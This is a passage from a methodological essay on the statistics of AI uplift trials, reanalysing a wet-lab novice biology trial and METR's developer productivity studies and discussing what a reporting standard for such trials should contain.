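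Suppose some of the 13 people who left the AI group would have completed the core tasks had they stayed, and none of the 12 who left the control group would have. Eight extra successes would bring the AI group to 12 out of 77, with a p-value of 0.064. A ninth would lower the p-value to 0.041, so the tipping point is nine of the 13, or 69%. Only four of the 64 people who stayed in the AI group succeeded, or 6%. It is hard to see why people who gave up would have been 11 times as likely to succeed as people who persisted. If one of the controls who left would also have succeeded, the tipping point would rise to ten.

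The lack of a significant effect is therefore robust to dropout. This does not make the result more precise, because any plausible way of filling in the missing outcomes adds only one or two successes to each group.

### Why the per-protocol result is not a check

The cell-culture result is less stable. In the main analysis, 53 of 77 people with AI passed, compared with 42 of 76 controls (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also report a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, in which 51 of 64 people with AI passed, compared with 40 of 64 controls (p = 0.025). The lower p-value is not enough to conclude that AI has a clear benefit once dropouts are excluded.

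The second comparison covers a different set of people, so it has a different estimand and is not a sensitivity analysis of the first. Like any per-protocol analysis, it can also mislead if different kinds of people left the two groups, which is possible even though similar numbers left each.

The per-protocol analysis also discards observed results. Subtracting its counts from the main analysis's counts shows that two of the people it excluded from each group had passed the cell-culture task.

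Removing the participants who left increases the difference from 13.6 to 17.2 points, mostly because it makes the groups smaller while barely changing the number who pass. When similar shares of two groups leave and few of the leavers pass, removing them roughly divides the difference by the share who stayed. In this trial 84% stayed, so this effect alone would raise the difference to about 13.6/0.84, or 16.2 points.

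Another weakness of the inclusion rule was that success itself could have put someone in the per-protocol group, because people could qualify either by attending 35 sessions or by succeeding at every task before the trial ended. However, all 128 met the attendance requirement, so the second route made no difference.

### Varying the cell-culture dropouts

A proper sensitivity analysis keeps all 153 people and varies only the unknown results. Outside the per-protocol group, 11 people with AI and 10 controls count as failures at cell culture.

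| Assumption about the 11 AI participants and 10 controls | AI passes (of 77) | Control passes (of 76) | Difference (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All would have failed (main analysis) | 53 | 42 | 13.6 | 0.059 |
| One AI participant would have passed | 54 | 42 | 14.9 | 0.041 |
| All would have passed | 64 | 52 | 14.7 | 0.03 |
| They resemble those who stayed in their own group | 62 | 48 | 17.4 | 0.01 |
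| All of them resemble controls who stayed | 60 | 48 | 14.8 | 0.03 |
| AI participants would have failed, controls passed | 53 | 52 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| AI participants would have passed, controls failed | 64 | 42 | 27.9 | below 0.001 |

The numbers of people in the fourth and fifth rows are rounded to whole numbers. The p-values in every row are somewhat too small because they are calculated as if the assumed results had been measured.

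The AI group does at least as well as the controls under every assumption about the dropouts, but statistical significance depends on a single person. The p-value of 0.059 is therefore weak grounds for saying that AI did not help with cell culture. Nor does the p-value of 0.041 prove that it did, since cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The differences in the first five rows range from 13.6 to 17.4 points, a spread much smaller than the uncertainty due to chance. AI probably helped people with this task, but the trial can't show by how much.

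### How many outcomes were missing?

The table may overstate the problem, because some of the 21 results counted as missing were probably failures. A person who attended 34 sessions without passing, for example, had most of the available time.

The attendance figures give a rough idea of how common this was. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and those in the per-protocol group attended an average of 38.9. The other 25 must then have attended about 27 on average, or between 24 and 31 allowing for rounding. Two people in the AI group withdrew within 48 hours, before using any of the models. The numbers 11 and 10 are therefore upper limits on the missing outcomes among those outside the per-protocol group, and the true range of possible effects is likely to be narrower than 0.4 to 27.9 points.

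### Does counting leavers as failures fit the estimand?

Hong and colleagues planned to handle discontinuation, withdrawal and departures from the protocol with a treatment policy strategy. That strategy needs results from people who stop early, but anyone who stopped coming to the laboratory had no other way to finish the tasks.

Whether a participant who leaves early has a missing outcome depends on how the outcome is defined. If it is completing the tasks in that laboratory within eight weeks, the person did not complete them, and nothing is missing. Counting a failure is then correct, though this is much like a composite strategy, which treats leaving as a form of failure. If the outcome is what the person would have achieved by continuing for the full eight weeks, it is missing, and counting a failure is an assumption. The second definition is closer to what a safety team wants to know,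 because a student's leaving for a better summer job reveals little about what a determined person could do with the same help.

Hong and colleagues treated the leavers differently when they analysed how long people took. They used a hypothetical strategy and *censored* people who left. That is, they used each person's data up to departure and assumed that the person would then have succeeded at the same rate as those who remained. In this analysis, the AI group took about six days less on average to pass the cell-culture task, counting only time within the trial (interval 1 to 11 days). The analysis is supplementary because it answers a different question. It adds to the evidence that AI helped with cell culture, but it draws on the same participants.

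### Which way is cautious?

Researchers often count people who leave a trial as failures because they consider this cautious. Suppose that, if everyone stayed, 50% of people would succeed with a treatment and 30% without it, and that 16% of each group leaves. Counting those who leave as failures lowers the success rates to 42% and 25.2%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16.8. Underestimating the effect is cautious in a trial of a new drug, but not in a trial of an AI system that might help people do harm.

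Counting dropouts as failures can also overstate AI's effect. Suppose AI has no effect and half of those who stay in each group succeed, but 10% of the AI group and 30% of the controls leave. The recorded success rates are then 45% and 35%, so AI appears to add 10 points. A developer might add unnecessary safeguards as a result.

No rule for handling missing outcomes is cautious in every trial. Researchers have to decide which error would do more harm, then test the assumption most likely to reveal it. When a null result would reassure people, the assumption to test is that participants who left the AI group would have done well and those who left the control group would not have.

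For the primary outcome, the extreme version of this assumption gives 17 successes out of 77 with AI and 5 out of 76 without, an uplift of 15.5 points. It requires all 13 leavers to have succeeded, which few people would believe. A milder version gives the leavers twice the odds of success of those who stayed in the AI group. This raises their chance of success from 6% to 12%, which adds one or two successes and leaves the two groups almost level. A safety team can therefore accept that dropout did not hide a large effect, even though the original assumption leaned in the less cautious direction.

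### AI use in the control group

In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI during the trial. Two had used it once, and two in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Sixty-five said they had never used it, and seven gave no answer because they had withdrawn consent or lost touch with the researchers. Hong and colleagues report that excluding the four did not change any conclusion.

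It is better to keep the four controls who used AI and divide the effect by the difference in uptake, which gives the complier average causal effect. In the AI group, 75 of the 77 people used the models, so the difference in uptake is 75/77 − 4/76 = 92%. The complier effect on cell culture is 13.6/0.92 = 14.7 points. If the seven controls who gave no answer had all used AI too, the difference in uptake would be 83% and the effect 16.4 points. Both estimates are probably a little high, because the calculation counts a control who used AI once as having used it throughout.

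For the primary outcome, such a correction cannot turn the estimate of −1.4 points into an uplift, but it does widen the interval. The upper end rises from 6.9 points to 7.5, or to 8.3 if the seven controls also used AI.

These calculations assume that assignment affected people's results only through their use of AI. Two facts about the trial support this. Both groups took the same four-hour course on using AI models before randomisation, so the course cannot explain a difference between them. The groups also gave similar ratings of effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign that the control group became discouraged.

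A bigger problem is that whether someone used the models at all is a crude measure of uptake. Some people in the AI group relied on them heavily, others hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image to them. The METR post points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it. People who learnt to use the same models better might gain more, and adjusting for uptake cannot show how much.

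### The lower pass mark and the new test

Before unblinding, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for the third core task and replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test. Readers can also check these two changes against the counts.

The pass mark could have affected the primary outcome, since success required passing all three core tasks. At the original, higher mark, some of the nine successes might have become failures, but no failure could have become a success. In the best case for AI, all four of its successes would remain and all five control successes would become failures, giving four out of 77 against none out of 76, with a p-value of 0.062. The lower mark therefore can't have hidden a significant effect on the primary outcome, whatever the individual measurements were.

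The change of test matters more for cell culture, where the z-test that Hong and colleagues originally registered gives a p-value of 0.042 and Fisher's test gives 0.059. They switched because so few people had succeeded. That is a good reason for an outcome with nine successes, but a weaker one for cell culture, where 95 people passed and 58 did not, enough for the z-test's approximation to work well. Fisher's test usually has a false positive rate below its nominal 5%, but it misses more real effects, which makes it the less cautious choice in a safety trial.

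The estimate is 13.6 points with either test, so a report that led with the estimate and its interval would give readers the same impression whichever test the researchers used.

### Models released during the trial

The treatment changed during the trial. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore estimates the effect of access to whatever models three companies offered that summer, not of any particular model.

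Reanalysing the data would not separate the models' effects. Comparing success before and after GPT-5 arrived would mix its effect with that of five weeks of practice, and many of the ablest people had already passed some tasks by then. The controls had the same amount of practice, so they could help correct for it, but the whole trial had only nine successes on the primary outcome, too few to divide by date. A developer that needs an estimate for one model has to choose that model when designing the trial, use it throughout, and accept that it may be out of date by the end.

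### Pooling the tasks

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks, including the warm-up, in a Bayesian analysis. They decided to do this after seeing the results. They fitted four models and compared them by *cross-validation*, which scores how well a model predicts results that were not used to fit it. A score closer to zero is better.

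| Bayesian model | Allows for differences in people's skill | Shares information between tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level, independent | No | No | −364.9 |
| Task-level, hierarchical | No | Yes | −362.7 |
| Participant-level, independent | Yes | No | −310.8 |
| Participant-level, hierarchical (chosen) | Yes | Yes | −309.0 |

Under the chosen model, AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% *credible interval* of 0.69 to 2.35. This means that, given the model and the prior, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. For a typical new task of the same kind, the ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The upper limit of 2.62 is the same as in the main analysis only by coincidence.

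The estimate for the core tasks rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the model also takes into account AI's apparent benefit on the other outcomes. That is reasonable if AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree. The scores offer little support for this assumption, because the two participant-level models differ only on this point and score almost the same. Allowing for people's skill improved the predictions far more than adding this assumption did.

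Hong and colleagues call the comparison of the four models a sensitivity analysis, and it does test assumptions about skill and the similarity of tasks. The pooled estimates were broadly consistent, although those for individual tasks differed. But when fitted to everyone randomised, all four models count people who dropped out as failures, so their agreement is no evidence about how dropout affects the results. The ratio for a typical new task is also a different estimand from the primary one and is better treated as supplementary.

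Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a best estimate of 0.69 to 2.4 for an average novice's uplift, which appears to be the interval from the Bayesian model. The planned analysis gives a wider interval, 0.24 to 2.62, so people who read only the summary would think the trial was more precise than it was.

The paper also breaks the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. A model that treats each person's furthest step as one result avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. Under this model, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending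 on the task.

### Rescoring one step

Rodriguez and colleagues found a scoring problem in one of those steps, choosing materials for the second core task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used, in their last attempt, a combination and a method that could have worked.

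Twelve people in the AI group completed the task, so the success rate at the practical stage was 21% of the 56 who chose correctly under the original scoring, or 41% of the 29 who did under the new scoring. The people who chose correctly may have been better at practical work, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials.

The new scoring changes the explanation for the null result but not the trial's final outcomes, and because it covers only the AI group, it cannot give a new estimate of uplift. Under the original scoring, a lack of practical skill seemed to stop most people, and a better chatbot might not have helped them much. Under the new scoring, bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice and cope better with badly written questions.

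### How forecasters read the null result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of controls and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

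Four successes out of 77 with AI give an interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the success rate. This is far below 27%, so it was reasonable for anyone who had expected that rate to lower their estimate. Someone who had expected AI to raise the rate from 6% to 12% had little reason to change their mind.

The forecasters expected the result to change, but slowly. Their median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their comparison of old and new models.

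### Trials with newer models

The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. This is a common problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in that field tested a model that was 21 months old. Sensitivity analyses can't correct for a model's age, because the trial has no data on how people would have done with later models.

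The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift, but it cannot replace a newer laboratory trial. None of its participants had to carry out an experiment. Ten had no scientific background and answered questions over two months, and the other 47 could already program and typically completed one long computing task each.

The METR post proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the cheaper tests that developers run on every model are still a good guide. This would suit models whose developers can tighten the safeguards after release, but not those that anyone can download and keep. Active Site plans to repeat its study. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift from newer models as something future trials could find. Until results from such a trial are available, the controls' results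 remain a useful rough baseline for what novices achieve without AI, but the uplift estimate applies only to the models of mid-2025.

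## What if people refuse to work without AI?

Anyone who repeats the laboratory trial with newer models will need a control group willing to spend weeks without AI. Such people are already hard to find among software developers. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, AI slowed developers down. A second randomised trial in late 2025 suggested a speedup, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR called the data an unreliable signal.

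### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

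The estimand was the percentage change in average completion time when AI was allowed. To estimate it, Becker and colleagues fitted the model

log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + *c* × log(forecast time without AI).

The forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty. Developers made it before the coin toss, so the assignment could not have influenced it. The effect is exp(*b*) − 1, where exp reverses the logarithm. The estimate of *b* was about 0.174, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

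Becker and colleagues checked this result in many ways:

| Analysis | Slowdown with AI |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 19% |
| Ratio of the raw average times, ignoring forecasts | 34% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times, one in each direction | 14% and 23% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported times | 25% (24% from reported times on the same tasks) |
| Only developers who abandoned no tasks | 21% |
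| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomised differently | 20% |

The raw ratio is higher partly because, by chance, harder tasks were assigned to AI. The average forecast of time without AI was 116 minutes for these tasks and 106 for the others. If completion times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for this difference reduces 34% to about 22%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the use of logarithms, which gives doubling the time on a short task the same weight as doubling it on a long one. Suppose two tasks take one hour and four hours with AI, but two hours each without it. The total is five hours with AI and four without, but the average logarithm is the same.

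The check on review times is the most informative. Developers often have to correct their code after another developer reviews it, and 27 tasks had not been reviewed when the trial ended. For these tasks, the main analysis used the group's average correction time, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 minutes without. The check instead used an hour for each unreviewed task in one group and no time in the other, then swapped them. Because the two groups were treated differently, the effects of these assumptions could not cancel out, and the estimate still showed a slowdown with AI both times.

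It is less certain that the slowdown is statistically significant. Becker and colleagues found that a method which resamples both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider confidence interval, and a standard error an eighth larger than the published one would bring the interval's lower end to zero. Developers breaking the rule against using AI is unlikely to explain the slowdown. They used AI in 3 of 54 recordings where it was not allowed, but this kind of contamination normally hides an effect instead of creating one.

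The trial may still have missed the work that AI helps with most. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to take part. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial's data suggest that such choices matter, because developers were not slowed down on the roughly one-third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings from AI.

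### The late-2025 trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, including AI agents, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before.

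According to METR (2026), returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The gap between the two groups is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The change from 19% more time in the earlier trial to 18% less among returning developers is about 2.3 standard errors if the two trials are treated as independent, which is more than chance usually produces.

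Better AI is probably part of the reason, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and only some of the original developers came back. Many participants had also become choosier about the tasks they submitted. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

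Three problems weaken the late-2025 results, and each needs a different remedy. Some people and tasks never entered the trial, participants abandoned some tasks after randomisation, and some recorded times were wrong.

### People and tasks that never entered

When a developer holds back a task, it is missing from both groups. The coin toss still makes a fair comparison among the remaining tasks, so the estimates of 18% and 4% could be accurate for the work that developers submitted. But they may not apply to other developers or to the tasks held back. METR says that selection probably biases its estimate of the speedup downwards, which is right if the estimand covers all of the developers' work, including the tasks they held back.

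This kind of selection can also hide progress over time. Suppose a developer has three equally long tasks, and AI saves 0%, 20% and 40% of the time on them. A year later it saves 20%, 40% and 60%, and a year after that it saves 40%, 60% and 80%. The true average saving rises from 20% to 40% to 60%. But if the developer withholds every task on which AI would save more than half the time, the trial will find average savings of 20%, 30% and 40%.

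Methods for missing outcomes are of little use here. Imputing an outcome requires some record of the person or task, and METR has no forecasts for tasks that nobody submitted. It also does not know how many there were. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks held back.

### Tasks abandoned after the coin toss

Some developers submitted a task, learnt that they could not use AI, and never finished it. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. These tasks were in the trial, so their times count as missing outcomes, which can bias the comparison itself.

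Suppose each group has five short tasks and five long ones. A short task takes an hour with or without AI. A long task takes five hours with AI and ten without. The average task takes 3 hours with AI and 5.5 hours without, so AI cuts the time by 45%. Now suppose developers abandon four of the five long tasks in the no-AI group. The average of the remaining six is (5 × 1 + 10)/6 = 2.5 hours, so AI seems to make tasks take 20% longer.

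METR's forecasts offer some protection. If the developers had forecast which tasks would be long, comparing tasks with similar forecasts would remove the error in this example. The forecasts cannot help with tasks that developers abandoned after finding them harder than expected. For those tasks, researchers can apply delta adjustment to the logarithm of time. For instance, if developers abandoned 10% of the no-AI tasks, and those tasks would have taken twice as long as finished tasks with the same forecasts, a measured time saving of 4% would become about 10%.

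This problem was small in the early-2025 trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks assigned to the no-AI group and six assigned to the AI group. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. Becker and colleagues asked the developers about these 24 tasks, reviewed them by hand, and concluded that the group assignments were not the reason. A team repeating the late-2025 design would need to publish the same counts for each group.

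### Time spent while agents are running

Developers who use agents often start one, then work on something else while it runs. Some told METR that they found it hard to say how long such a task had taken, so the times for these tasks are recorded but may be wrong.

Suppose a task takes a developer 50 minutes without AI. With an agent it takes an hour, including 20 minutes the developer spends instructing the agent and checking its work. AI appears to make the task 20% slower if the developer reports the full hour, but to cut the time by 60% if they report only the 20 minutes of attention. The second figure is closer to the estimand because the trial is about the developer's time.

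The error can also go the other way, making AI look more helpful than it is. A developer who keeps checking an agent during a no-AI task may take longer over that task, which is a form of spillover. Researchers could recalculate the effect under different timing rules if they had the records. METR (2026) used one possible rule in a study of its own staff. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as work if the person typed at least one message to an agent in it. Each window counted once, however many agents were running.

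Better timing would not solve every problem, because both trials randomised tasks one at a time. Developers who can hand over only some of their tasks to agents have fewer opportunities to run several agents at once. METR suggests letting participants work on multiple tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks that several agents can share.

### How much could the missing work change the result?

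Researchers cannot estimate the effect on tasks they never saw, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. The overall effect is a weighted average:

overall effect = observed share × observed effect + missing share × missing effect.

An independent analyst combined all the tasks in METR's public dataset and estimated that AI cut completion times by 6%. Suppose half the work is missing and someone believes that the true overall saving is 20%. Then

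20% = 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × missing effect,

so AI would have to save 34% of the time on the missing work. The answer depends heavily on how much is missing:

| Share of work missing | Overall saving if AI saves 20% on missing work | If it saves 34% | If it saves 60% | Saving on missing work needed for 20% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 11.4% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 25% | 9.5% | 13% | 19.5% | 62% |
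| 50% | 13% | 20% | 33% | 34% |

METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the bottom row probably overstates how much is missing. The 6% is also uncertain. If the observed effect were within METR's interval for new developers, from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown, a missing half would need a saving of between 25% and 49% to bring the overall saving to 20%.

The shares should be measured in working time, because a few long tasks can make up much of it. For example, a developer might submit nine tasks that take two hours each without AI, and withhold one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. The withheld task is a tenth of the tasks but accounts for 20 of the 38 hours, or 53%. If AI saves 6% on the submitted tasks and 90% on the withheld one, it saves 19 of the 38 hours, about half. Weighting each task equally would give an average saving of 14%.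 METR's regression weights tasks equally but averages logarithms, and on that scale the saving on the missing half in the main example would have to be 32% instead of 34%.

That half may exaggerate the benefit, because without AI the developer might never have attempted the 20-hour task. AI would then have produced one extra piece of work, which may be worth much less than 18 hours of the developer's time.

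The independent analyst also tried to work out what the missing tasks and developers might have added. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, the estimated saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The estimates for individual developers went up to 25%. The analyst then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and proceeded as follows:

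1. Add the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task to the overall 6%, which gives 13% for missing tasks. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
2. Do the same starting from the fastest developer's 25%, which gives 25% and 32%, an average of 28.5%.
3. Average the two results. The rounded figures give 19%, and the analyst reports 20%.

The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speedup. The one-hour cut-off produced a bigger gap than other choices, and the highest of 57 individual estimates is probably high partly by luck. The third step weights two scenarios equally without evidence that they are equally likely. The analyst warned readers not to treat 20% as a best guess.

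Still, the exercise shows that METR's small observed effect is compatible with a much larger overall one. If the missing work resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall time saving could be about 20%. Nobody observed that work, so the actual saving is unknown. It could be higher than 20%, because the missing work may include tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI.

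### METR's proposed redesigns

METR listed six ways to continue the research:

| Proposal | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people might agree to work without AI, and to finish | Long projects may not fit |
| Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers | Developers could not withhold tasks | People could still decline to take part, and the tasks may not resemble their work |
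| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Developers would have less reason to pick tasks according to the rules | More people may refuse, and the result would be less precise |
| Observational data, such as records of AI use | Nobody would have to give up AI | There is no randomised comparison |
| Questionnaires | They are cheap and can cover all of a person's work | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
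| Tests of agents working alone | Nobody has to work without AI | They measure what the AI can do, not how much it helps a person |

A short, well-paid experiment with fixed tasks would avoid most of the problems within the trial. Researchers would know which tasks each person received, could see which ones they abandoned, and could record time accurately. But the results would apply only to those tasks. That limitation matters less in a safety trial, where researchers usually want to know about a particular task, than in a study of ordinary work.

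Randomising developers instead of tasks would make the estimate less precise for the same number of tasks. In the late-2025 trial, each developer completed about 14 tasks. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2, the cluster formula from the section on non-adherence would give 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.6, so 800 tasks would carry about as much information as 222 tasks each done by a different developer. Developers who are unwilling to do half of their work without AI are also unlikely to accept a 50% chance of doing all of it without AI.

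As a compromise, researchers could assign fewer tasks to the no-AI group, an option METR does not list. Developers might submit nearly everything if they had to do only one task in ten without AI. However, a 90 to 10 split needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as an even split for the same precision.

Higher pay helps only if it covers what people lose by working without AI, and that loss grows as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without. In a later survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence and suggests repeating the question with a real chance that people who name a price lose access to the tools.

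### What METR has published since

METR had already begun looking for alternatives. A week before it announced the redesign, it published the study of its own staff, based on 5,305 records of seven people working with the agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once.

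METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound. In most of the 34 cases it checked, the language model's time estimates were longer than people's. The records also leave out work done without AI, and someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a similar warning about its own estimates of engineers' effort, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

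The trial's estimate of uplift is too low because it lost tasks on which people most wanted AI, and the estimate from these records is too high because they contain only tasks for which people chose to use it. The two estimates are not strict lower and upper bounds, because they cover different people and different work.

The survey, which METR published in May 2026, covered 349 technical workers and measured speed and value separately. Respondents reported a median speedup of three times with AI, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Selection was a problem here too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew that participants in the early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points.

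The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and criticised its use of a staff survey. METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them.

In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using evidence from inside the company instead of a new trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also included scores for unreleased models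 and the company's own analyses of AI speedup.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. The lowest of these is well below that interval, so a reader who saw only the interval would underestimate how much the result depends on the choice of analysis.

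This approach avoids the problem of refusal, since nobody had to work without AI, but it has no control group. METR had to compare Anthropic's progress with the company's earlier progress, then judge how much of the change was due to AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

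The evidence was strong enough for METR to challenge Anthropic's own account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also continues to test public models directly. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure by direct testing too.

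## What should a standard for AI uplift trials contain?

Researchers have not yet agreed which checks an uplift trial should report, so METR, OpenAI and Active Site each chose their own. A common standard could borrow much from clinical research, but it would also have to cover problems that drug trials rarely face, such as a treatment that its maker updates during the trial.

### What researchers have proposed so far

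The most detailed proposal is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from 2026. Its 33 guidelines cover a trial from the first hypothesis to data sharing, each with practical steps and reasons. Under guideline 26, researchers should choose one primary outcome in advance, together with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Under guideline 18, they should not change their scoring during a trial or, if they must, should report the results under both the old and new scoring. Hong and colleagues would therefore have had to publish their results at both the original and the lowered pass mark. Guideline 29 requires sensitivity analyses.

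The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework. The research community has not reviewed it systematically, no team has piloted it, and there is no evidence yet that following it improves research. The paper calls for expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses the framework to design studies, although an earlier section offers the guidelines to researchers as a planning checklist.

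*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower. Its main standard, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote in consultation with 23 experts, is for benchmark tests, in which a model answers set questions. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, including on statistical power and control participants' exposure to AI. The standard covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. Several of its items would suit trials. Under these, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. The main standard has no item on sensitivity analysis. The closest item is on reporting results under alternative testing conditions, which changes the test but not the assumptions behind its analysis.

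Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts about the problems researchers face in practice, and 16 agreed to talk, only one of whom worked for an AI company. From the interviews, they identified nine challenges and nine possible solutions. They judged only one challenge to be specific to language models, which is that the treatment can change during the trial without the researchers knowing. One expert described a model that began refusing more requests although it had supposedly not changed. The comparison is still fair if everyone gets an update on the same day, as the novices did with GPT-5, but if some participants get it before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. The experts suggested that developers keep a fixed version available until the trial ends.

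Paskov and colleagues left statistical errors out of their classification because the experts they interviewed worried more about defining an effect and applying it elsewhere. The interviews are therefore a good guide to which assumptions might fail, but contain little about how to test them.

### Where the guidelines depart from clinical practice

Guideline 29 lists 14 things to check, from missing data to the order in which people did the tasks. One weakness, shared with the broad list in the 2013 tutorial, is that researchers don't have to say which assumption each check tests. A team could appear to have followed most of the guideline by trying several regression models and sets of covariates that all assume outcomes are missing at random.

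| Check in guideline 29 | When it is a sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|
| Handling of missing data | When the new assumption is plausible and could change the answer |
| Other measures of the outcome | When researchers agree on what to measure but not on how |
| Dropping outliers | When the recorded values may be wrong |
| Other covariates or regression models | When the right choice is uncertain |
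| Differences in how much people used the AI | Rarely, because the analysis usually estimates a different effect |
| Learning and task order | When each person works both with and without AI, so that one task may affect the next |
| Changes to the AI system | When the estimand concerns one version and the main analysis assumes the others worked equally well |

A better guideline would require a sentence like this for each analysis: "We assumed that people who left would have scored as well as similar people who stayed, and our conclusion would change if they had scored 12 points lower."

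Guideline 13 needs only a new label, since the complier average causal effect that it calls a "sensitivity check" is really a supplementary analysis.

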